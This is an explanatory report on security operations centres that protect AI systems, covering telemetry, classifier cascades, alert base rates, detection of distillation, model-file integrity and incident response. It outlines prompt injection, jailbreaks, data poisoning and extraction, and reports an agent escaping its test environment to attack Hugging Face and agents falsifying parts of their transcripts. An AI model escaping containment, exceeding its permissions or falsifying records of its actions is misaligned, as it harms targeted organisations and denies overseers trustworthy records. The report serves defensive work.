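# Security operations centres for AI systems: monitoring, threat intelligence sharing and patch validation

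## What is a security operations centre for AI systems?

A security operations centre (SOC) is a team that monitors an organisation's computers around the clock, investigates alarms and responds to attacks. Businesses, universities and government agencies run their own SOCs or pay contractors to run them. The staff of an AI SOC monitor AI models and the software around them, investigate signs of attack or misbehaviour, and step in when something is wrong. Various organisations already do some of this work under different names, but other parts have only been announced or proposed.

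### The ordinary centre and its neighbours

MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide from an American non-profit research company, describes a security operations centre as the focal point for detecting, analysing and responding to incidents. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, divides its work into collection, detection, triage, investigation and response. That list appears in the *Non-Paper regarding the Cyber Solidarity Act* (2023), a position paper by 21 European response teams on a draft EU law.

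A security operations centre typically collects records of logins, file changes and connections from laptops, servers and network equipment in a central store. Detection rules search the records for suspicious patterns and raise an alert when, for example, an accountant logs in from two continents within an hour. A first-tier analyst decides whether the alert deserves attention. A second-tier analyst reconstructs what happened, and a third tier does forensic work and looks for intruders who triggered no alert. If the break-in is real, the team locks the account, isolates the machine and starts the clean-up.

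Most alerts in a security operations centre are not linked to a real attack. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were. At that rate, even if a screening tool caught 99% of real attacks and passed on just 1% of harmless alerts, analysts would still receive about a hundred false alarms for every real one. A centre that monitors AI systems has no obvious way to avoid this problem.

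FIRST's *Team Types Within the Context of Services Frameworks* (2024), from the international association of response teams, counts the SOC as one of four basic types of team. To see how they divide the work, suppose intruders exploit a flaw in booking software that many hospitals use. One hospital's SOC notices the odd logins. The country's computer security incident response team (CSIRT, also called a computer emergency response team) helps the hospital recover and warns other organisations. The software maker's product security team, or PSIRT, deals with the flaw itself. FIRST's *Product Security Incident Response Team (PSIRT) Services Framework* includes notification, coordination and disclosure among such a team's services. The health sector's information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), a non-profit membership body, shares traces of the attack with its members.

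In practice, many CSIRTs monitor networks themselves, and some organisations have both a SOC and a CSIRT while others have only one. The 21 European teams warn that neither name reliably indicates what a team does, and they would prefer lawmakers to name the function instead.

### Two meanings of "AI SOC"

Most search results for "AI SOC" describe AI that helps analysts in an ordinary security operations centre, not a centre that protects AI systems. Darktrace's *AI SOC*, a glossary page from a security vendor, uses the term in the first sense, and the survey by Ndichu and colleagues covers 119 publications on AI that filters, ranks and connects alerts, including background work on the problem. Titles do not reliably distinguish the two meanings. Chawra's *From SOC to AI SOC, Autonomous Security Operations at Scale* describes AI that augments human experts, while IBM's *From SOC to AI-SOC*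 describes a centre that protects AI models from attackers. NIST, the US standards institute, covers both tasks in one draft profile but names them separately, as managing the cybersecurity risks of AI systems and using AI to improve cybersecurity.

From here on, "AI security operations centre" means a team that protects AI systems, whatever tools its analysts use. The two meanings overlap when analysts use an AI assistant to read alerts, because the assistant also needs protection from attackers, who can plant text in the logs it reads. American government documents now sometimes call AI "super intelligence" or "SI" because President Trump directed the executive branch to adopt the term, as MeriTalk's *Federal CISO* explains.

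### Inside one deployment

A deployment is one running installation of a model, together with everything around it. For example, when a passenger asks an airline's customer assistant to change a flight, the serving software receives the message and puts the airline's system instructions in front of it. These instructions describe what the assistant is for and what it should refuse. The software may also add documents to the input, such as the fare rules. It then runs the input through the weights, which are the numbers produced by training that determine how the model responds. A safeguard classifier, which is a separate model, inspects the message or the draft answer and can block it. Finally, the model calls a tool, the booking system, and the permissions on that tool determine whether the assistant can change only one passenger's booking or everyone's.

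An attacker can target any of these parts, and a defender can often repair one without changing the others. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, divide the subject into models, data, software frameworks, run-time environments and hardware, and stress that the AI is only one component of a larger system. In one of their cases, LangChain, a toolkit that connects language models to other software, had an arithmetic component that executed Python code, and a flaw in it let attackers run their own code. Fixing this required repairing the toolkit, because retraining a model would not have removed the flaw.

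### Who sees the logs, and who can change the model

How much a defender can see depends on telemetry, the records a system sends to the people monitoring it. Those records, and the ways to fix the system, depend on where the model's weights run. Developers distribute models in three ways.

| How the model reaches users | Who can see the logs | Who can change the model |
|---|---|---|
| The developer hosts it, and customers send requests over the internet | The developer sees requests and answers, within its privacy terms; each customer sees its own traffic and its own tools | The developer changes weights and its own classifiers; the customer changes its own instructions, documents and permissions |
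| Customers run it on their own servers or devices | The customer; the developer sees only what the customer sends back | The developer supplies new versions; the customer usually decides when to install them |
| The developer publishes the weights for anyone to download | Whoever runs a copy; by default the publisher sees nothing | Whoever runs a copy, who may also strip out safeguards; the publisher can release a new version but cannot recall the old one |

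These entries depend on where the computing happens, and a contract can change them. For models that customers run, the US National Security Agency wrote detailed guidance with other American agencies and partners in four countries. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) makes the operator responsible for logging inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors, restricting access to the weights, keeping a fingerprint of every release, and being ready to return to the last version known to be good. The guidance expressly excludes organisations that only use a system somebody else deploys, which depend on what the host will tell them.

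Parties other than the developer and customer may also be involved. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* summarises a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants, who observed that resellers, cloud companies and other intermediaries may hold the technical records or the means to make repairs. The participants wanted contracts to settle this beforehand, with audit rights and a duty to notify customers of incidents.

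All the deployments that descend from one model, or take their updates from one source, form a fleet. Many of them are variants, whose model or surroundings differ from the original. For example, a customer who wants to run a model on a small device may store its weights less precisely, as 8-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. Smith and Ingram point to research in which this compression itself triggers hidden malicious behaviour. So even if the original is found to be safe, the compressed copy may not be, and only the customer may know that it exists.

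### What such a centre faces

*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides from the NIST workshop, proposes two categories of AI incident. In the first, an attacker compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system. In the second, the use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) splits the second category into misuse, where somebody intends the harm, and accidents, where nobody does.

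A slightly different division works better for a security team: attacks on the system, misuse through the system, and unauthorised actions by the system itself. Unauthorised action is a narrower class than accident or malfunction. Raunak and Cihon count invented facts and flattery that feeds a user's delusions as malfunctions. Those problems are serious, but mostly not a security team's job. An agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) that breaks into another company's computers clearly is a security team's job. In the summer of 2026, an agent belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

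Five attack types are common. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, and the model follows them. The victim is often the user. For example, an email assistant opens a message to summarise it, and a line in the message tells it to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Smith and Ingram mention a similar flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, where the documents that guided the model could cause a data leak. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. For example, a user whose request for a bomb recipe has failed asks for it again as a scene in a novel.

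Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker tampers with the training data so that the finished model misbehaves, perhaps only when a secret signal is present. In a 2017 experiment, researchers trained a model on doctored pictures, which made it mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign whenever the sign had a small yellow square on it. The model behaved normally without the square, so a routine accuracy test would have revealed little.

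Model extraction means copying a model's abilities by querying it many times and training another model on the answers. A rival might open hundreds of accounts and collect a million replies without accessing the weights. A cruder attack uses a malicious model file, which looks like an ordinary download of weights but contains code that runs when someone opens it. Smith and Ingram report that investigators found more than 100 such models on Hugging Face in early 2024, and others were still turning up a year later. The files exploited Pickle, a common Python storage format that can run code when loaded.

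The kinds of event overlap and can be hard to tell apart. McGregor argues that misuse becomes a security incident once a model has guardrails, because a hosted model that serves a request it should refuse has failed as a secured system. Raunak and Cihon classify model theft as an attack but training an uncensored model on another model's answers as misuse, although the queries might look identical in the logs. When an agent suddenly sends files to a stranger, the analyst who gets the alarm cannot know at first whether the agent is acting on an injected instruction or without any outsider's instruction.

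"Unauthorised" is also ambiguous. TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era* raises the case of an incident whose source is an internal agent "doing what it's authorized to do". For example, an agent with permission to delete old records can delete the wrong ones. The centre therefore has to determine whether the action went beyond what the owner wanted, and it can do so only partly by checking technical permissions.

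*AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) cites an analysis of 169 incidents between 1988 and 2021, 95% of which involved no attacker. That figure should not carry much weight today, because it is based on incidents that reached the public media, where quiet manipulation would seldom appear, and it predates the spread of agents with access to tools. It is still a decent reason not to assume that an intruder caused every strange output.

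### What familiar tools miss

Ordinary security tools look for stolen passwords, strange programs, unusual connections and crashed servers. IBM argues that an attacker can manipulate a model while it remains available, authenticated and compliant. In the earlier airline example, a document the assistant fetches might contain a hidden instruction to grant refunds. The passenger's login is valid, the request arrives through the normal interface, the assistant has permission to issue refunds, and the server is running normally. Conventional logs would show nothing wrong, so the attack could be detected only by comparing the content of the exchange with what the airline wanted.

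IBM adds an organisational reason, which seems to me at least as important. When a model behaves oddly, staff treat it as an engineering problem and ask data scientists to retune it, and nobody asks whether an adversary caused it. IBM sells security services and offers no figures for how often this happens, but ExecutiveGov reports that participants in the NIST workshop had a similar worry. They said that monitoring networks, devices and identities may not capture prompt injection, changed model behaviour or unauthorised actions by agents. They added that isolating one machine may not stop an agent that has access to several connected services, and that investigators can struggle to reproduce what went wrong because a model may give different outputs under similar conditions.

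Conventional security tools are still useful for protecting AI systems. Smith and Ingram hold that an attacker with access to the computers will often find a conventional intrusion into the AI component more practical than the mathematical attacks common in the academic literature. In late 2022, for instance, attackers uploaded a fake software package under the name of a component that PyTorch, a widely used AI framework, depended on. Machines that installed it sent usernames and private files to the attackers. Ordinary monitoring has a fair chance of detecting this kind of data theft. Much of the advice from the NSA and its partners is also standard security practice, such as strong authentication, isolated environments and prompt software updates. An AI security operations centre needs all of this, plus records of models' inputs, outputs and actions.

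### Where the work sits today

Sharing threat intelligence and validating patches matter, alongside monitoring, for defending many AI systems at once. Threat intelligence is analysed information about attackers, their methods and the traces they leave. Patch validation means testing that a fix stops the attack and does not break what worked before. A patch here can be any protective change, from a new line in the system instructions to new weights.

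Different organisations mostly do these jobs. Whoever runs a deployment monitors it, membership bodies and government groups circulate warnings, and developers test their own fixes. McGregor's rough count of organisations that deal with AI incidents includes about 19 ISACs, 16 threat intelligence bodies, 23 incident reporting bodies and 5 connected with vulnerability databases. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) likewise treats sharing, reporting and response as separate activities.

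Recent government plans would bring in more participants. In July 2026 the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information on cybersecurity vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that Britain announced in October that a ministry, the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute would jointly work out how to contain incidents with AI agents. CNA reports that in November a US task force was still discussing national standards for how developers report safety incidents.

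It is unclear whether any single body already combines monitoring, sharing and patch validation for AI systems, though some come close. The *Non-Paper regarding the Cyber Solidarity Act* notes that a national CSIRT can combine the services of an enterprise response team, a SOC and an ISAC, so combining monitoring and sharing would not be new. Carnegie Mellon University has a response team specifically for AI. A developer that hosts its own model is well placed to monitor it and test fixes, but only for the copies it runs.

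## What would the centre monitor, and what can it detect?

A centre can collect telemetry at eight layers of an AI system, from the user's request down to the chips that run the model. The guidance from the NSA and its partners mentions most of them. To spot an attack at any layer, the centre has to know the baseline, meaning what the telemetry normally looks like.

| What the centre records | Attacks it can reveal | Normal baseline | What stays invisible |
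|---|---|---|---|
| Requests and outputs | Jailbreaks, attempts to draw out training data | The product's usual subjects, lengths and languages | Harm that depends on who is asking and why |
| Safeguard classifier scores | Repeated probing of a safeguard | A steady daily share of high scores | Attacks that score low |
| Query patterns across accounts | Model extraction, coordinated misuse | Accounts that differ in timing, payment and subject | Activity spread over several providers |
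| Retrieved documents | Prompt injection | Known sources that change rarely | Injected instructions in ordinary wording |
| Agents' tool calls and credentials | Unauthorised actions, stolen keys | The tools, destinations and hours typical of the task | Actions outside the logged tools |
| Fingerprints of weights and configuration | Tampering, swapped files | An exact match with the approved release | Flaws already in the approved release |
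| Training data and pipelines | Data poisoning, tampered software builds | Listed sources, changes with a named approver | Poisoned examples that look ordinary |
| Serving hardware | Theft of weights, deliberate overload | Typical load, outbound traffic and firmware versions | Leaks through power use or radio emissions |

Baselines are easier to establish for narrow products. Nearly every conversation with the airline assistant concerns a booking, so a request for computer code stands out, although a snowstorm can triple the traffic in an hour. A general chatbot gets questions about homework, poetry and chemistry, so few individual requests look unusual. The NSA and its partners recommend watching for drift in the data and for frequent or repetitive inputs. Repetition is a useful sign because some attacks need many similar queries. Smith and Ingram describe one in which an attacker reconstructs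 recognisable pictures of people from a facial recognition model.

### Documents, tools and machines

Prompt injections often arrive in retrieved documents. A useful log records the source, date and fingerprint of every document that entered the model's input. If the airline assistant starts granting unusual refunds, an analyst can use the log to find the documents the assistant read beforehand.

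The centre's own AI tools are exposed in the same way. Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* that language models cannot reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted data when both are in the same input. In their prototype, a filter removes known injection patterns from log entries before an AI assistant processes them, and a second check limits the assistant's answers to a short list of approved actions. The prototype also reports blocked attempts to the analysts, who would not otherwise know about them.

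For agents, the tool calls often matter more than the text. An agent that reconciles invoices normally opens the accounting system and one mailbox, so a connection to a new internet address or a request for administrator rights is worth checking. Tool-call records are also the most likely place to notice that an agent has left its test environment, as an OpenAI agent did in 2026.

The centre also needs a baseline of normal use for each credential. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report from the developer of the Claude models, describes criminals who stole companies' keys to AI services and used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A stolen key passes every login check, but a change in what its user requests, or where the requests come from, might reveal the theft.

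An agent that makes one tool call every ten seconds makes 2,880 calls in an eight-hour night, and a thousand such agents make nearly three million. People can't read that many, so a centre would probably use simple rules to check every call for new destinations, bulk deletions and changed permissions, and have a model summarise the rest. It can keep the full record only around suspicious moments, but it may then discard something that later matters.

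Some of the record may also be missing or encrypted. Developers withhold a model's reasoning partly because rivals want to train on it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) describes an operation to extract such reasoning. Withholding it means that a customer's own centre sees what an agent did but not the reasoning that led to it.

For training data and software builds, the centre mostly checks provenance. The NSA and its partners recommend keeping a catalogue of trusted data sources and setting contract terms for data from third parties. Software builds need similar care. Smith and Ingram cite configuration errors in the build pipeline of TensorFlow, a widely used AI framework, that would have let an attacker produce malicious releases. Poisoned data is harder to find. In some research, attackers planted a hidden trigger by changing only the labels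 on training examples, so inspecting the examples themselves would have revealed nothing odd.

On the serving hardware, a large unexplained transfer out of the building could mean that someone is copying the weights. Unusual slowness could come from an overload attack or from ordinary heavy use. Side channels, such as a chip's power use or emissions, usually leave no log, and the NSA guidance treats them as a matter for physical protection.

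### Classifiers in stages

Inspecting every exchange with a capable model would take a lot of compute. A staged system needs less, because a lightweight classifier scores every exchange and a better one scores only those that look suspicious. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Anthropic that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

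The cheap stage is a linear probe. For each token (a word or part of a word), a language model computes a long list of intermediate numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* the learned weights, *b* a constant, and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A running average over successive tokens prevents one odd word from triggering an alarm. The model already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

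When the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, also scores the exchange. It processes the request and the answer together, because some attacks are hard to recognise from either one alone. The system then combines the two raw scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45, and refuses if the result is too high. Escalation only takes some computing time, so the designers could let the probe escalate far more exchanges than they would want to refuse.

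Cunningham and colleagues tested the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, in a shadow deployment that ran alongside the live service. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal. At 10 million requests a day, that would mean about 550,000 escalations and 5,000 refusals. The 0.05% covers both real attacks and innocent questions, and it does not measure how many attacks got through.

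The new system improves on earlier ones mainly by needing less computing. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues trained one classifier for inputs and another for outputs on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. That system refused 0.38% of production traffic and increased computing by 23%. The new system refused 0.05%, but Cunningham and colleagues also give 0.073% for their own version of the older design, and two intermediate designs refused even less than the final one. The final design's computing overhead was 3.5% of the older design's.

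The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. Testers spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which Cunningham and colleagues define as an attack that draws detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Testers of the older design found 13 in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would yield between three and four on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. This calculation treats attempts as independent, which they surely weren't. The new system is probably more robust, but one discovery is not enough to establish by how much. The system also covers only one family of dangers, and fraud or hacking would need other classifiers.

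### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose that a service receives 10 million requests a day and 100 of them are malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. The analysts then get 95 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so only 0.9% of the 10,095 alerts are real. In general, if *m* is the malicious share of traffic, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is:

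md / (md + (1 − m)f)

When *m* is one in 100,000, even a very small *f* dominates the result. The 95% is a plausible assumption. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak exchanges, Cunningham and colleagues' best probe held the attackers' success rate to around 1.4%. An attacker with a new method might succeed much more often.

False alarms matter less if the system merely blocks a request, since each one then only annoys a user. If people have to investigate, at five minutes an alert, 10,095 alerts take about 840 hours, which is an eight-hour day's work for 105 analysts. A second check that catches 95% of the attacks among those alerts and wrongly flags only 1% of the harmless requests would leave about 90 true alerts and 100 false ones, which two analysts could handle.

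That calculation assumes that the two checks make their mistakes independently. They rarely do, because the requests that survive the first check are the difficult ones. A student's question about nerve agents may well look alarming to both. If the second check wrongly flags 30% of the harmless requests that fooled the first (a figure chosen only for illustration), most of the benefit disappears:

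| | True alerts | False alerts | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Two independent checks | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Two checks with shared errors | 90 | 3,000 | 2.9% |

Checks share errors when they have similar training data or use the same evidence. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on jailbreak attempts, the scores of two separate classifiers correlated more with each other than the probe's scores did with a separate classifier's. Combining the probe with a classifier gave the best protection. So using activations as well as text helps, even though both checks were trained on the same kind of examples. The prototype of Gazani and colleagues is more prone to shared errors, because it asks the language model under attack to judge whether the incoming alert contains an attack.

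Evidence from outside the text is more promising. Suppose the 10 million requests come from a million accounts with ten requests each, and the centre investigates only accounts with three or more flags in a day. If false alarms were random, an innocent account would reach that threshold about once in eight days across the whole service, while an attacker who sent 50 malicious requests would reach it almost at once. False alarms aren't random, because the student will ask several questions about nerve agents. Counting by account still removes many of them, but an attacker would naturally respond by spreading the work over many accounts.

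### Linking accounts

Model extraction can be detected well from patterns in account activity because it takes so many queries. Companies legitimately use the same technique, called distillation, on their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of covertly distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would look unremarkable for a busy customer.

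Anthropic names signals but not an algorithm. Clustering programs generally link two accounts if they share something unusual, such as a payment card, a network address or a nearly identical prompt. One link is weak evidence that they are related, since a family may share a card. Accounts with several links form a cluster, which the program scores as if it were a single customer, based on its total volume and how narrow a range of topics its prompts cover.

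In the traffic that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek, accounts shared payment methods and showed identical patterns and coordinated timing. One typical prompt, an instruction for Claude to act as an expert data analyst, was harmless in itself but became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The largest campaign, with over 13 million exchanges, shifted nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, a coordinated move that is rare among ordinary customers.

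These attributions come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest, though it cites matching request metadata and, in some cases, corroboration from industry partners. In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made the same accusation against those laboratories and three others in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). China has publicly rejected such claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

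The joint advisory adds signals that any provider could check, such as heavy use relative to the subscription price, or a new account that runs at its maximum from the start. It also recommends subtly altering responses to suspected extractors. That makes false alarms more troubling, because a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it.

Clustering has limits. Resellers can mix extraction with ordinary customers' requests, and Anthropic found one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that OpenAI complained to Congress in February 2026 about unauthorised resellers and "third-party routers". The NSA, CISA and FBI warn that the operators spread their work over several providers so that no single company sees the pattern. According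 to Tom's Hardware, buyers also acquire logs of conversations from legitimate accounts, in which case there may be no abnormal behaviour to detect.

Detection of distillation attacks has apparently improved. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claims, on early evidence, that distillers now harvest around 90 to 99% less data. The company put its false-positive rate below 0.1% and banned tens of thousands of accounts, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes defences that include both a two-stage classifier for extraction attempts and controls on moving reasoning data between accounts.

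All these figures are Anthropic's own, and a company can only count the extraction it recognises, so the true reduction may be smaller. A false-alarm rate near 0.1% is less of a problem here than in the earlier example, because extraction is not rare. An extractor also needs a great many answers, so a defender who misses half of them still has many others to detect, whereas a jailbreak for a weapon recipe may need to succeed only once.

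Coordinated misuse can be much smaller in volume. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes suspicious activity that the company noticed in mid-September 2025 and later identified as an espionage campaign, which it labelled GTG-1002. The operators used Claude Code, a programming agent, against about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that some of the break-ins succeeded.

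*Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that the model did 80 to 90% of the work and that the operators, whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state, posed as a security firm doing defensive tests. A classifier that evaluates one exchange at a time would struggle to detect this pretence, because real security testers also scan servers and try passwords. Any difference would appear only over a longer record, such as dozens of unrelated targets, or stolen data where a tester would write a report. *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*, from The National CIO Review, reports that Anthropic responded with new classifiers and began work on earlier detection.

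By September 2026 Anthropic had concluded that an attacker's technical skill no longer helped investigators judge who they were dealing with, because AI lets lone operators run campaigns that once needed a skilled team. GTG-1002's methods had by then spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. A separate Anthropic analysis of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 found that orchestration, rather than skill, now separates high-risk from low-risk actors. The company extended its probes to cover orchestration. Automated safeguards and human investigators had together found the banned accounts. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* also lists outside partners and public sources among the origins of the company's leads.

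### Logging against privacy

To link accounts, the centre needs records going back weeks that show who paid and where they connected from. Many customers don't want a developer to keep such records. A hospital or law firm may sign a contract that requires the developer to delete requests immediately. Under European data protection law, network security can justify processing personal data, but companies must keep only the data they need and delete it when they no longer need it.

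The worry about privacy is reasonable, because request metadata can identify individuals. Anthropic used it to trace some of the fraudulent accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek, and the same method would work on a journalist or a dissident. Log retention can also conflict with deletion rights, since the NSA and its partners want log backups that nobody can change, while European users can in many cases demand erasure. One way around this is to encrypt each customer's logs with a separate key and destroy that key when the data must be erased.

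A centre can do quite a lot without storing text. The probe described above runs while the model is answering and needs to keep only one running number between tokens. The service could block a dangerous answer immediately and store only the time, the score and the account. It could also keep the text of flagged exchanges for a short period and delete everything else. With 5,000 refusals a day, though, it would still be storing many private conversations, most of them innocent if attacks are as rare as in the example.

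Another option is for software on the customer's premises to analyse the full logs and send the centre a daily summary, such as 48,000 requests, 31 high scores, two tool calls to new addresses and no configuration changes. The centre learns that something is wrong and can ask the customer to investigate, but it cannot read the exchange. An intruder who controls the customer's server can also falsify the summary. Very small counts may identify a person, for example if only one employee uses the system at night.

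When analysts discover a new attack, they need logs to find out whether anyone has already used it. If the centre has deleted its logs but the customer has kept its own, the centre can send the search to the customer and get back only the number of matches. Storage is seldom the main obstacle for text, because 10 million exchanges a day at 20 kilobytes each come to only about 200 gigabytes. Analysing the exchanges takes far more computing and staff time than storing them.

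### Checking model files

Integrity checks are much more exact than classifiers. A program runs the whole model file through a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint, commonly 64 characters long. Changing a single weight among billions produces a completely different fingerprint. The centre records the fingerprint when it approves a release, then recomputes it whenever a server loads the file and at intervals afterwards. A mismatch means the file has changed. Statistical false alarms are almost impossible, although the change may be an update that somebody forgot to register.

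The check is only as reliable as the stored record, so the NSA and its partners recommend keeping each release in a tamper-proof archive and the fingerprints in a separate vault. They also recommend digital signatures, which show that the file came from the holder of the publisher's secret key. Signatures matter for downloads because an intruder who can replace a file on a website can often replace the fingerprint posted next to it.

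The NSA guidance also calls for monitoring a model's configuration for unauthorised changes. For the airline assistant, that would include the system instructions, the classifier's threshold and the permissions on the booking tool. Someone who can raise the refund limit could let the assistant issue larger refunds without changing the weights.

A matching fingerprint does not show that a model is safe. If someone poisoned the training data, the approved file contains the hidden behaviour and still passes the fingerprint check. Smith and Ingram therefore recommend searching downloaded models for malicious code and hidden triggers, testing them in isolation, and enabling the safe-loading options that many AI libraries offer. Those options have gaps. Keras, a popular toolkit, added a safe mode but can still fall back on vulnerable code to stay compatible with older files. Scanners for malicious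 code are more mature than methods for finding hidden triggers in weights, so a centre should trust a clean result from a code scanner more than one from a trigger search.

The centre needs a separate fingerprint entry for each model variant in a fleet, because compressing or fine-tuning a model legitimately changes its fingerprint. The probes may also need adjusting for each variant, because they depend on the activations of a particular model. Customers who run their own variants might agree to send back a version number and the result of the check, which reveals nothing about their conversations. For published weights, the publisher can post signed fingerprints so that users can check their downloads.

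## What happens when an alarm sounds, and how fast were real incidents noticed?

Suppose the airline assistant normally grants ten refunds an hour, and one morning the rate rises to sixty. A detection rule raises an alert, and an analyst has to decide what it means. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), published by an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), covers such cases. It keeps the usual steps of incident response, from triage through containment and recovery to a review afterwards, and adapts each to systems that contain a model.

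### Attack, defect or drift

In triage, the analyst confirms that something is wrong, works out which components and customers it affects, and assigns a priority. The fifty extra refunds an hour, at €200 each, cost the airline €10,000 an hour, so the analyst can't leave this alert until the afternoon.

With an ordinary server, the analyst would look for an intruder or a bug. A model can also drift, meaning its accuracy declines because its inputs have changed. Perhaps the airline has just cancelled a route, and thousands of passengers are describing a situation that the assistant handles badly. The pattern and timing of the refunds give the first clues. Refunds caused by an attack tend to cluster around one document, account or phrase. A defect usually appears right after a new release or configuration change, and drift tends to build up over days. None of these signs is reliable, and CoSAI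 warns that measured drift can be a symptom of poisoned data.

The analyst can test the explanations by replaying recorded conversations and changing one thing at a time, with the booking tool disconnected so that the replays don't pay out more refunds. If the refunds stop when a certain document is removed, a prompt injection is likely. If they stop when the analyst restores last week's system instructions, the update is the most likely cause. A single harmless replay is weak evidence because the model's answers vary. If an injected instruction works one time in ten, there is about a 12% chance that 20 replays will all look harmless, and it takes 44 replays to bring that chance below 1%.

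### Containment

The team can usually stop the damage before it knows the cause. The options for the airline range from removing one document to switching everything off:

| Measure | What it stops | What it costs or misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine the suspicious document | The instruction hidden in it | Copies elsewhere, and anything the assistant has already stored in its memory |
| Revoke the assistant's refund credential | All refunds through the assistant | Passengers wait for staff, though the assistant still answers questions |
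| Return to an earlier version | A defect in the new release | Does nothing about a malicious document |
| Shut the assistant down | Everything it does | The whole service |

Rolling back to an earlier version, a standard fix for a faulty server release, may not help when an AI system has read a malicious document, because an older model that reads the same document could well follow the same instruction. CoSAI therefore matches containment to the system's design. A team clears the memory of an assistant that remembers past conversations, quarantines the sources of one that retrieves documents, and disables an agent's tools.

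In CoSAI's sample division of duties, an AI engineer takes the model offline, and the incident commander is accountable for the decision and consults the lawyers. The airline should also decide in advance when the person on duty may act without waiting for the commander.

### Evidence

CoSAI recommends making forensic copies before containment, because clearing a memory or replacing a model destroys evidence. The copies should include the system instructions, user prompts, the model's version, parameters and weights, its raw outputs and tool calls, and the state of the document database. The airline can revoke a credential before making the copies, because revoking it destroys no evidence.

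A disk image and the network logs would cover most of what an investigator needs from an ordinary server, but raw outputs matter more with a model because nobody can count on reproducing them. A language model usually picks each token partly at random. Recording the random seed, the number that determines the sequence of picks, makes an exact replay more likely, but differences in hardware or in how the server groups requests can still change the answer.

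An agent's transcript is also weaker evidence than a server log if the agent can influence what goes into it. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI agents involved in the July attack on Hugging Face. They worked for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts, always on a small scale. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements may be true if they refer to different records. Either way, investigators should compare a transcript with records the agent cannot write to, such as network logs.

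The investigators' own tools may fail too. When Hugging Face analysed the attack, it first sent the attacker's commands to commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on its own servers, which also kept stolen credentials in-house, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The disclosure advises others to have such a model ready before an incident. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise warns responders not to assume their tools will work on real attack material.

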